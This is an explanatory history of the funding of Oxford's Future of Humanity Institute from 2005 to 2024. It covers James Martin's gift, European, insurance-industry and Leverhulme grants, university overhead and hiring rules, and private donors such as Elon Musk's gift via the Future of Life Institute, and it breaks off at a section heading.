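# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was funded, 2005–2024

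## What was FHI, and how did money reach a research institute inside Oxford?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term future and the technologies that might transform it. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff included philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. In the early years they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as technologies that improve memory or attention. From about 2010 they moved towards studying existential risks, especially those from artificial intelligence, which could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute wide attention.

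FHI began as a three-year project. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford over £70 million, which Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, calls the largest benefaction in the university's history up to then. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's first team. Anders Sandberg, who was on that team, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it had only three salaried researchers, including him, besides the director. At its largest, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. It lasted sixteen years beyond the original three, and throughout that time it depended on continued funding from people outside the university.

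### Who controlled what

Bostrom and his colleagues chose what to study. In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described "an opportunistic research agenda", one that went wherever new insight would most help humanity to navigate its future. They had no such freedom over staff or money, because the institute sat inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which held its grants and hired its people. An early 2019 advertisement for FHI's Senior Research Scholar post listed the Faculty as the department and FHI, with its street address, under "location". The successful candidate became a university employee on the university's pay scale.

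Central university offices, above the Faculty, decided whether Oxford would accept a funder's money. The tests in the University of Oxford's *Donations and research funding* policy concern academic freedom, the university's reputation and its duties as a charity. Donors also have no say in appointments, because under the *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024) the university keeps the right to nominate candidates and run the selection for academic posts that a donor supports. The university's *Financial Regulations* bind everyone who manages funds it holds. Bostrom could therefore find a research question and a philanthropist keen to fund it, but he had no power to bank the money or sign an employment contract.

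Control over hiring also gave the Faculty some control over FHI's research. Sandberg remembers that some early recruits had to be people whose work would make sense to the Faculty members from outside FHI who sat on the appointment panels. In exchange, FHI had Oxford's name. Ough reports that staff valued the connection enough to be reluctant to give it up even when the institute's survival was in doubt.

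### Kinds of money

An endowment is money that the recipient invests, spending only the return, so a large enough one can pay salaries indefinitely. Sandberg lists no endowment among FHI's sources of income, all of which would run out.

The Martin money came as a fixed-term programme grant, which supports a team working on a broad theme for a set number of years. A research grant pays for a particular study, and the funder expects specific outputs in return, such as papers, workshops and reports. In company-sponsored research, a firm pays academics to work on one of its own problems. The reinsurer Amlin, for example, paid FHI to work on a question about the models insurers use to predict catastrophes. The last type of funding is gifts, which range from a few pounds to many millions.

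Oxford's legal categories are slightly different. The university's *Donations* guidance distinguishes between gifts, grants and contracts. A gift is a voluntary transfer with philanthropic intent, and the donor may keep no control over it, explicit or implicit, once the university has accepted it. A grant supports specific research under constraints that the sponsor sets. A contract obliges the university to deliver a defined result or service and the sponsor to pay for it. Money from a philanthropic foundation can be a gift or a grant, depending on its terms.

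Any of this money may be restricted or unrestricted, but funders and Oxford use these terms differently. To a funder, unrestricted money (also called general support) is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. Sandberg uses the word in this sense to describe grants from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the American grantmaker that became FHI's largest funder. Oxford applies it to donations for the general purposes of a department, a division or the whole university. If a donor assigns money in writing to a sub-unit of a department, as FHI was, the university counts the donation as restricted unless it is below £10,000 or the department can spend it within the financial year. So a large gift "to FHI, for whatever FHI thinks best" would be unrestricted to Bostrom but restricted in the Faculty's accounts. The Faculty could not divert it to other uses, such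 as a lectureship in ancient philosophy, though FHI still had to go through the Faculty to spend it.

### Overheads

Overheads are the share of a grant that pays for what a university needs to support a researcher beyond the salary, such as heating, payroll and libraries. British universities calculate them by a common method. UKRI (2022), the UK's public research funding body, divides the cost of a project into directly incurred costs (the project's own staff, goods and services), directly allocated costs (staff and goods that several projects share) and indirect costs (those not tied to any particular project). The total, plus a margin to keep the institution sustainable, is the "full economic cost". A University of Cambridge briefing for its humanities researchers lists personnel and finance departments, libraries and central computing as examples of indirect costs.

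According to UKRI's *TRAC Quartile Rates* (2021), the middle half of UK universities had indirect costs of between £45,662 and £55,650 for each full-time researcher in 2020–21. Office buildings added roughly £5,700 to £8,700, bringing the total at the lower end to just over £51,000. On paper, these overheads were much higher than a junior researcher's salary. The FHI post advertised in 2019 had a starting salary of £32,236. The overhead figures are national, and Oxford's own may have differed.

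Few funders pay all of that. In 2016 the European Commission added 25% of a project's direct costs for overheads, and the US National Institutes of Health generally added 8%, according to *the dark art of costing* (2016), a post on a research funding blog. For a researcher whose pay, pension and travel come to £45,000 a year, the Commission's rate gives the university £11,250 towards overheads. If overheads are at the lower national figure, the university is left about £40,000 short. The shortfall is partly notional, since one more philosopher adds little to the cost of running a library, but some of it is real. Oxford charges its divisions for space and services, plus a "contribution charge". The Humanities Division, the Faculty's parent, was due to pay about 9% of that charge under the University of Oxford's *Budget Assumptions 2025/26* (2025). A faculty that takes in a large and fast-growing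 institute has reason to ask who will cover the shortfall.

Oxford considers that question before it submits a grant application. The University of Oxford's *Job Description* (2025) for a research funding associate includes checking each application for recovery of the full economic cost and for its demands on space. The university's accounting guidance for donations contains no equivalent rate or check.

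### The path of one grant

Suppose an American foundation agrees in January to give FHI £200,000, in two yearly instalments, for a researcher to spend two years on pandemic risk.

The university must first decide whether the money is a gift or a grant. A gift goes to the Gift Registry, which verifies the source of any donation over £20,000 and banks it in a separate account held by the Oxford University Development Trust. An individual American donor would give through Americans for Oxford, to which the Future of Humanity Institute directed its US donors. If a foundation wants a budget and progress reports, the money looks more like a grant, and the central Research Services office handles it. Some donations involve both offices, because the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes* of June 2020 require Research Services to endorse any donation that a department wants to class as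 research income.

The university must then accept the money. For a grant, staff in Research Services check a new funder's ethical standing, read the terms and accept the award on the university's behalf. This is the first point at which a grant can stall. The University of Oxford's clinical neuroscience department warns its researchers that the process may take a while if there is a contract to negotiate. In one case described by Ough, Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who led a Covid-19 forecasting project in 2020, wanted to extend it to the whole world. Philanthropic funding was on offer, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

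Once Oxford has accepted the £200,000, the finance staff open an account for it. If the gift is restricted, the donor must state its purpose in writing, and an internal email is not enough. The staff also set the budget at the amount received, excluding pledges. FHI's best-known complaint is about this stage. Sandberg writes that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the Faculty after the funder and the university had both approved it. An FHI administrator turned this into a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford".

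FHI can now try to hire. *Managing Awarded Grants*, a University of Oxford page, describes how one department recruits. The process starts with a request form, and the department wants to know clearly how the post will be funded. If the Faculty did the same, the foundation's instalments would cause a problem, because with £100,000 in the account and £100,000 still to come, somebody would have to decide whether to risk a two-year contract. The salary must also fit an Oxford grade, however generous the donor.

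The Faculty then advertises the post. For the 2019 post, applicants submitted three research ideas, longlisted candidates did a two-to-four-hour exercise, and interviews followed in March, a few weeks after the longlist. That was quick, but other appointments stalled at this stage, and Sandberg calls it nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. From 2020, the Faculty's freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising blocked most appointments.

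If hired, the researcher signs a 24-month contract, which the university may extend "subject to available funding". Short contracts also suited FHI because dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", in Sandberg's words. Terms of two or three years let FHI take chances on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. Only about 30% were offered an extension. The institute's administrators were on short terms too. FHI once advertised an 18-month project manager job whose duties included "actively seeking funding" for the institute.

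Most of these Oxford documents date from 2020 or later, and two come from medical departments. An FHI administrator in 2007 may well have used different forms.

### The main funders

| Years | Funder |
|---|---|
| 2005–2014 | James Martin's gift, through the Oxford Martin School |
| 2006–2008 | European Union |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI), distributing Elon Musk's donation |
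| From the mid-2010s | European Research Council |
| 2017 and 2018 (major awards) | Open Philanthropy |
| Throughout | Private individuals |

The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* page gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, but Sandberg counts a second round of School money, for a programme on future technology, that lasted until 2014. Both dates can be right if the School did not regard the later programme as direct funding of FHI.

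### How good the evidence is

No full set of FHI's accounts appears to be public. The fullest list of its income is in Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which Oxford's research archive describes as an oral history and research summary published by FHI itself. Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the beginning and warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. He divides FHI's funding for 2005–2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares total 100%, leaving no room for the FLI grants of 2015 or for the European Union, which paid for what the same report calls FHI's first major project. The individual amounts and dates are probably more reliable than the percentages.

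Open Philanthropy's grant pages record its own decisions, so they are good evidence of what it awarded and why, but weaker evidence of what FHI did with the money. Ough's history draws on interviews with many former staff, but it appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds, as the article discloses. It also quotes Sandberg's report, so the two are not fully independent; the 308 emails appear in both.

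The university has said very little. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated its earlier short statement that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Even the case against FHI therefore comes largely from people who worked there, such as its former administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that in those years the institute kept suffering badly for being uncooperative.

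## What did James Martin's gift pay for, and why did it not last?

James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his name and his money in computing. He wrote more than 100 textbooks, and in *The Wired Society* (1978) he described how computers and telecommunications would change everyday life. One of his main worries, according to the Oxford Martin School's biographical page *Dr James Martin*, was that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about large questions. When he gave money to Oxford, he wanted it to go to researchers who would work across disciplines.

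By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), he had already come across Martin, who also produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. He then made his case to the development office, which raises money from donors.

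FHI's staff used to say that the university liked to seat wealthy donors beside exciting academics at dinner, and that Martin was "blown away" when Bostrom talked to him there about existential risk. Ough calls this lore. Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point. Such a dinner may well have taken place, but Martin died in 2013 and nobody who was there has given a first-hand account.

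Sandberg recalls that after FHI was founded, Martin followed its research closely and argued for it whenever he visited Oxford. Martin saw the 21st century as "make or break", a view close to Bostrom's.

### How large was the gift?

The Oxford Martin School puts Martin's original donation, given in 2005 as an endowment, at $100 million. This is the safest figure to use because it comes from the School itself, and the figures reported in sterling vary. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gave £60 million, while Ough later gave over £70 million. Exchange rates may explain some of this difference. *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010) converted $50 million to £32.6 million, and at that rate $100 million would be about £65 million. The Independent printed £100 million in 2009, probably by mistaking dollars for pounds.

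The School could expect £3 million a year from the endowment indefinitely, according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an item from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. That is 5% of £60 million. The School planned to spend its money through a hub with "changeable spokes", a phrase that IFTF, a Californian forecasting organisation, took from the School's website. The hub consisted of a director, a few administrators and about ten fellows, and the spokes were research institutes, including FHI.

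The endowment belonged to the School, so FHI had no claim on Martin's capital, only on whatever the School chose to pay it for a fixed period. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first ten years, lists ten institutes and programmes as starting in 2005. An equal split of £3 million a year would have given each of them £300,000, before the School paid for its own staff and fellows.

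### The first grant

The School extended FHI's original three-year grant, and Sandberg puts the total at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is about £200,000 a year, whether the period is counted as six years (£217,000) or seven (£186,000). This estimate is consistent with FHI's report that in 2008–09 about half of its budget came from the School and half from donors, who gave roughly £231,000.

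The School's £200,000 a year would have covered four or five researchers and nothing else, judging by a research fellowship that FHI advertised in 2012. The fellowship paid between £29,099 and £39,107, or £36,000 to £49,000 with about a quarter added for pension and National Insurance. If the director's post cost £80,000, which is a guess, the money would have covered that post and two or three researchers, but not overheads, travel or workshops. Salaries were somewhat lower in 2006, so it would have covered slightly more then. These estimates fit the three salaried researchers FHI had in its early years, when European Union money and private gifts also helped fund it.

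Such a small team was easily depleted. FHI reported that Bostrom and Sandberg were its only research staff for half of the period from 2008 to 2010, because one fellow was on maternity leave and another had only just started.

FHI's first grant was slightly above the School's average, though. In its first ten years the Oxford Martin School raised and invested £50 million in 45 teams, or about £1.1 million each. Martin's gift made the School rich, but the School spread its income widely, and even a favoured institute got only enough to employ a handful of people.

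### What the School wanted in return

While the School's other institutes studied migration, ageing or emerging infections, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was to look ahead for long-term issues that cut across them all. Its first web page announced four initial programmes: global catastrophic risks, maximising human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. Under the last of these, FHI proposed to study a question few funders would have supported in 2005, which was what the simulation argument (that we may be living in a computer simulation) implies about humanity's future.

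The School did expect its institutes to work with one another, and in October 2006 FHI held a joint workshop with Savulescu's programme on the ethics of the new biosciences, which the School also funded. It expected research to affect policy too. Sandberg writes that under Ian Goldin, the School's founding director, researchers had to do excellent work and also answer the "so what?" question by explaining how their findings could change the world. If they could, the School was happy to support their policy work around the world. Sandberg remembers this as helpful because it encouraged FHI to be ambitious.

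These were light conditions for an institute whose purpose was to influence how humanity handles its future. The harder constraint was the time limit.

### The matched-funding scheme

In March 2009 Martin offered the School up to $50 million more, provided other donors gave the same amount within a year. He matched each gift as it came. The first was an offer of £800,000 for research into inner-city life, which stood to receive £1.6 million with Martin's match. The scheme reached its target despite the financial crisis. According to Newman, 30 donors, including the financier George Soros, gave at least $1 million each. The resulting $100 million, half of it Martin's, is separate from the $100 million he gave in 2005.

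More than 35 teams applied for matching funds, and the School chose 19 projects, none of them FHI's. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010) marks every newly funded institute and project, and it lists FHI only as an existing member. To benefit, Bostrom would have needed a larger donor than FHI had yet attracted. By Sandberg's count, private individuals gave FHI a total of £760,000 before 2016, less than the single gift for inner-city research.

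Failing to win matched money may also have contributed to FHI's loss of School funding. Of the ten institutes and programmes that began in 2005, six, including FHI and Savulescu's programme, had stopped receiving School funds by the end of 2012. The other four were still receiving them in 2015. Three of those, working on infections, migration and ageing, had won matched money for new projects in 2010, and the fourth, on science and innovation, hosted a new programme on cities that had also won it. A large outside donor seems to have been the surest way to keep School funding, but ten cases are suggestive at best, and donors may simply have backed the institutes that the School would have kept anyway.

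The School's general policy also worked against long-term support. Goldin described the School as a "kickstarter" for experimental research, whose programmes would grow into independently funded institutes and free its money for new ideas. To qualify, a team had to show that its research could not have happened without the School. An institute that attracted other funders would find this harder to show each year.

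Competition for the money was also fierce. At about the time FHI's first grant ran out, the School invited applications for new programmes and received 330. Six teams won and shared £6.4 million, according to the Oxford Times article *University researchers share £6m*. The endowment that had paid for FHI's first researchers now paid for researchers working on quantum technology and vaccines. The Oxford Martin School still chooses programmes competitively, and for its twentieth anniversary it picked four new ones from more than 60 ideas.

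### The programme on future technology

In 2011 FHI in effect received School funding a second time, when Bostrom won money for what became the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. This was formally a new programme, not an extension of FHI's grant, and it had its own name, website and project manager. But Bostrom directed both, they shared offices, and the programme's subject was one of the four on FHI's first web page.

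Sandberg gives the School's contribution as £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, with £225,000 from a private donor. Over three years, the School's money comes to £400,000 a year, twice the earlier rate. At the salaries above, that would pay for six or seven researchers as well as a director and a project manager. Sandberg (2012) forwarded an advertisement for one of the posts to a mailing list. It was the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship, a three-year post on machine superintelligence. Tamas, a technology investor, presumably paid for at least part of it and may be the unnamed private donor.

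The programme was to look thirty to fifty years ahead and to work out how far such predictions can be trusted. Its best-known result was on a much more immediate question, how easily computers could take over different occupations. Carl Frey, an economist on the programme, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department, estimated that 47% of American jobs might be at risk. Sandberg calls the figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". It was an estimate of how many jobs consisted of work that machines might become able to do, but many people read it as a forecast of unemployment.

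The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* also lists *Superintelligence* among the programme's products. This is fair, but the first grant and FHI's private donors supported the book's early stages, since Bostrom began it in 2009 as one chapter of a work on existential risk. The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's conferences on artificial intelligence. The School's £1.2 million paid for much of the work that made FHI famous.

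### When did the money end?

Sources give three dates for the end of the School's funding. The School's FHI page gives 2012, and Sandberg gives 2014. The School's page on the future technology programme says that programme's grant ended in 2015, and Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says the School funded FHI itself until 2015.

The ten-year report confirms that the School counted the two grants separately. It ends FHI's entry at 2012 but lists the programme, under Bostrom's name, as still running in 2015. The 2018 announcement treats the two grants as one.

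Sandberg and the School still differ by a year on when the second grant ended. The School's date is more likely to be the formal end, because it comes from the funder and refers to that grant alone. The superintelligence fellowship also supports the School's date. Applications closed in late February 2012, so a three-year term would have run into 2015, though Tamas's money may have covered the last months. Sandberg may be giving the years in which FHI received or spent most of the money. If the £1.2 million had to last from 2011 to 2015, the yearly rate was closer to £300,000 than £400,000.

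FHI lost its most important advocate at the School when Martin died in 2013, but the policy of moving on to new teams is enough on its own to explain why the funding ended. There is no sign of a quarrel. The ten-year report included a two-page spread on FHI three years after direct funding had stopped, and in 2018 Charles Godfray, by then the School's director, publicly welcomed FHI's new money from Open Philanthropy.

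The School did keep paying for one part of the work. In 2015 it started a Programme on Technology and Employment, led by Frey and Osborne, to continue their research on automation. This research perhaps had the clearest practical relevance of anything the future technology programme had studied. Bostrom had to look elsewhere for money to study superintelligence.

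## What did European, industry and foundation research grants pay for, and what did they cost FHI?

The Martin School's money paid for only a small team, so from 2006 FHI also competed for research grants. Over the next ten years it won them from the European Union, an insurance company and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Bostrom complained that such grants drew the institute away from the problems it most wanted to study. His complaint applies much more to the insurance company's money than to the other grants.

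### ENHANCE

FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics of human enhancement. The European Commission funded it through the Sixth Framework Programme, then the EU's research budget, after inviting proposals on research that might improve people's mental and physical capacities. According to CORDIS, a coordinator in Bristol led the project, which covered cognition, mood, sports performance and life extension. The partners wanted to know what follows when healthy people use technologies developed for the sick, such as a drug for attention disorders that may also help a healthy student revise.

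Oxford worked on the cognition part of the project. FHI split this work with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose offices it shared, and the blog post *EU ENHANCE project* (2006) describes FHI's special assignment as the ethics of cognitive enhancement. The partners promised to review the science, assess it philosophically, help policymakers and inform the public. They were to do this through workshops, a conference, academic papers, popular articles and a website. Sandberg's post gives no figure for Oxford's share of the money, so it is hard to tell how many salaries it covered, though even one would have mattered to a team of three researchers and a director.

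Sandberg says openly that the team produced the "deliverables" the Commission required and used the project to protect time for the questions that really interested them. This seems to have worked, since FHI also pursued two topics that were not part of ENHANCE. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a mind into a computer, and published a technical roadmap for it the next year. In 2008 it also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject.

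ENHANCE itself was also not much of a diversion when it began, since human enhancement was one of FHI's four original programmes. The 2006 blogger, who plainly sympathised with Bostrom and Sandberg, was amazed that the EU would pay for such work, given European distaste for altering human genetics. FHI concluded only around 2010, after numerous papers, reports and workshops, that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than artificial intelligence or global catastrophes.

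### Amlin and the shared models

An insurer that covers houses against hurricanes uses a catastrophe model because the worst storms are too rare for it to rely on its own past claims. The model is a program that simulates thousands of possible years of storms and estimates the losses in each. The results help the insurer set prices and decide how much money to hold in case of disaster. But much of the industry uses the same few models.

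Suppose ten insurers each rely on a model with a one-in-ten chance of badly underestimating hurricane losses. If the models are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. One insurer may fail after a major storm, but others will probably survive to pay their claims and take on its customers. If all ten use the same model, the chance that they all underestimate their losses is one in ten. The market is then much more fragile, even though no single company has taken on more risk. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, may make things worse if they rely on the same model.

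The reinsurer Amlin brought this problem to FHI. The collaboration began in May 2013, and Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) stresses the danger that models contain hidden assumptions that may stop holding as the world changes. The financial crisis of 2007–8 was an obvious warning of this danger. Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, said in Insurance News' *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk* that insurers had "largely escaped this contagion" but were vulnerable if they took a model's output for granted. FHI already had a link with the industry through Peter Taylor, a research associate who had started a network to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurers. Even so, Sandberg believes this was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department.

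Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, or about £300,000 a year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI from day to day, told Nick Beckstead in 2014 that its annual budget was about £700,000, which directly paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator (Beckstead 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI, and warned readers that he might be biased towards asking it easy questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that more than 80% of the budget came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. The dates suggest that these were the Martin School's future technology programme and the Amlin collaboration. If so, Amlin was providing over two-fifths of FHI's income.

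A researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year for salary, pension, office rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, events and administrative support. At those rates, Amlin's money was enough for four or five people. Another grant had ended and FHI's application for a successor had failed, so without Amlin the institute might have lost key researchers and the staff who kept it running.

With this money FHI studied the biases of people who work with models and how beliefs about risk spread through the insurance industry. Oxford Martin School's *Assessing the dangers inherent in systemic risk modelling* (November 2014) reported that Beale had spoken at a London briefing on the project. The main product, a scoring system for systemic risk, came out in 2015. A company could presumably use such a score to judge how much its own reliance on models added to the danger for the whole market,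 which it could not learn from an estimate of its own likely losses.

FHI later handed the research over to a further collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. Sandberg says this was because the work, though useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, was "not a natural fit". FHI had been more ambitious at the start. In *Vacancy at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an advertisement for someone to manage the Amlin project, it promised the chance to build "a world-leading research programme". But by the time the Amlin money ran out, FHI had won other grants and no longer needed to rely on the insurance industry.

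The Amlin work is the clearest case of funding diverting FHI from its priorities, though the institute gained more than the research itself. The project manager was free to contribute to the rest of FHI's work. Amlin would probably not have given the money to anyone else working on existential risk, so FHI was not competing with its allies for it. FHI's managers also hoped that good research on a more conventional risk would make people more willing to listen to them about stranger ones.

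### The European Research Council

In August 2015 Bostrom won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds researchers' own proposals in open competition. He proposed to find a better alternative to the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that society should hold back from a technology that might do grave harm until scientists understand it better.

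Bostrom saw two faults in the rule. First, the investigation it calls for can itself be dangerous. For example, some scientists make a virus more infectious to learn how a pandemic might start, and a laboratory accident could start one. Second, the rule treats the difficulty as a lack of scientific knowledge, when the disagreement is often moral. Two people may accept the same estimate of a danger and still reach different decisions because one cares more about people who will live in a thousand years.

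According to CORDIS, the team planned to start with moral uncertainty. It would use voting theory to work out how someone unsure which moral theory is right should decide, roughly as an election combines the preferences of voters who disagree. It would then add several kinds of ignorance about the facts, including the "anthropic shadow", a bias that may make the past look safer than it was because nobody is alive to observe a history in which humanity died out. Finally, the team would test its methods on geoengineering, on biotechnology that can be used for good or harm, and on machine intelligence, and derive practical rules from these cases.

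The EU grant was €2,066,976, according to the project's data sheet, *Uncertainty and Precaution*, which the website Opendata, web and dolomites copied from the EU's open data. The sum is usually rounded to €2 million, as in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). All of it went to Oxford, for a term from October 2015 to September 2020, which works out to about €413,000 a year. At the Commission's usual rate, about a fifth of the total, or one year's funding, would have gone to overheads.

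FHI had a lot of freedom in how it used this money. CORDIS lists 14 publications for *Uncertainty and Precaution*, and 11 of them, judging by their titles, concern artificial intelligence, dangerous biology or threats to humanity's survival. One is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on the possibility that some future technology will by default destroy any civilisation that develops it. Another is a long report by Eric Drexler on how advanced AI might develop as a collection of services. A third proposes a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing any enormous profits. The older data sheet also credits the project with a paper arguing that alien civilisations may be asleep until the universe cools down, a subject only loosely related to guidance on the precautionary principle.

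FHI even changed one of its promised case studies. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, information hazards (the risks of spreading true but dangerous knowledge) have replaced geoengineering. Several people at FHI were already working on information hazards.

It is less clear whether FHI delivered the replacement for the precautionary principle. The same periodic report, which covers the year to March 2021, still describes a combined decision framework as future work. But it also treats a workshop in mid-2020 and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, as future events, so FHI probably wrote most of the text earlier. None of the 14 titles is obviously the promised framework. Researchers also often credit several funders for one paper, so the ERC may have paid for only part of some of the listed work.

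### The Leverhulme grants

By April 2014 the Leverhulme Trust had agreed to fund an FHI project on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures containing different numbers of people. The grant was to pay for Ord, part of the time of the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and a new researcher. The subject was close to FHI's own concerns. Part of Bostrom's case for preventing extinction is that extinction would rule out an immense number of future lives, and the strength of that argument depends on whether it matters if people who could have existed never do.

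In 2016 FHI became a partner in the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led from Cambridge and funded by a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. The grant was for the whole centre, and Sandberg gives no figure for FHI's share. He credits the centre and other new AI projects of the time with connecting FHI to engineers and policymakers. In a review of FHI's finances, Open Philanthropy (2017) named the Leverhulme Trust and the ERC among FHI's current funders.

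### Did the grants pull FHI off course?

Bostrom made his complaint in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers included many of FHI's potential donors. A reader of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post about how to spend money on reducing AI risk, had doubted that much of a donation to FHI would go to that subject. Bostrom replied in a comment that FHI lacked unrestricted money and future guarantees, so "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced it to do some less relevant work. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against the institute.

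He was asking for money, so his comment should be treated with caution. But Sandberg, who quotes it, made much the same complaint in 2024, when FHI had closed and was no longer raising funds. Sandberg recalls that in the early years researchers might have to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and to fit in with the academics around them.

The early publication figures are inconclusive. From November 2005 to July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, plus 43 articles and book chapters and five books. If the director and three researchers wrote all the journal papers, they averaged nearly six each per year. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said about four a year was typical for an FHI researcher. Unpaid associates may have written some of the early papers, but grant work clearly did not stop the institute from publishing. It may even have encouraged more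 papers, since academic funders expect them. Sandberg suspects that a fair amount of this output served the grants more than FHI's purposes.

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, in 2014 Bostrom could work almost entirely on what he thought most important, and so could Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher whose fellowship Alexander Tamas paid for. The others could largely do so, but institutional funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on them. The grants therefore mainly restricted Bostrom's colleagues. They interfered little with his own research, and he finished *Superintelligence* while Amlin was providing much of the budget.

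Amlin's funding diverted at most about two-fifths of FHI's budget for three years. That estimate counts everything Amlin paid for as a distraction, although the money also helped the institute in other ways. ENHANCE matched FHI's interests when it began, and the ERC and Leverhulme grants matched them throughout. Bostrom was right that FHI had to go where the money was, but most of its grants funded work fairly close to what it wanted to do.

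### The cost of uncertainty

The timing of grants may have harmed FHI more than their subjects did. In April 2014 FHI had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016, and the project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end eight months before that. Its reserves and general funds came to about £100,000, or seven weeks of spending. It had recently drawn on them to pay two researchers who were between grants, and Beckstead's notes describe such gaps as a frequent problem. About eighteen months earlier, FHI had advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but it could afford only one. It hired another a year later.

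Applications also took time and often failed. A joint proposal with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, FHI's counterpart in Cambridge, had just been rejected. Another application, to the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, had reached the final round and, if successful, would fund a fraction of Sandberg's salary and half of a junior researcher's post for one year. Because each grant covered so little, FHI had to keep applying, which took senior staff away from research. Three years later FHI still got most of its income from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict".

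### What the grants earned in Oxford

Grants also gave FHI academic credentials that the Faculty could recognise. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Competitive research grants reward people who can produce both. The ERC's reviewers had judged Bostrom's proposal against those of established scholars from across Europe, and Oxford's philosophers could respect that judgment even if they had no interest in superintelligence.

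The university also gained. ERC grants contributed to its overheads, while for a post funded by a philanthropist, FHI could usually get Oxford to waive the full economic cost and accept an £8,000 infrastructure charge plus rent. Oxford also submitted FHI's research on existential risk, under philosophy, to the national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each university gets. Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* presents Bostrom's advice to governments as evidence that the university's philosophy research had influenced policy. This shows that FHI's work had some value to the Faculty, although the evidence concerns its policy advice rather than its grants.

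Ough thinks the mismatch between the two currencies grew as FHI became better known and attracted money with fewer obligations. This is plausible, because a researcher with an ERC grant has to produce papers that other academics will accept, and a researcher on unrestricted money does not. But the evidence comes from FHI's side, and Bowerman was explaining why the institute and the Faculty differed, not claiming that grants had kept them together. FHI's staff saw having to write for other academics mainly as a burden, and were glad when donors began to relieve them of it.

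## What did Elon Musk and other private donors give?

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, promised $10 million for research on keeping artificial intelligence beneficial. The money went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity in Boston, and FHI had to compete for a share of it.

FLI had just held an AI conference in Puerto Rico, in which FHI took part, and published an open letter calling for safety research. Musk said that seeing leading AI researchers agree on the subject had persuaded him to fund such research. Galef (2015) announced the gift for FLI in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. CSER (2015), FHI's counterpart in Cambridge, which had Musk as an adviser, reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

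### The competition

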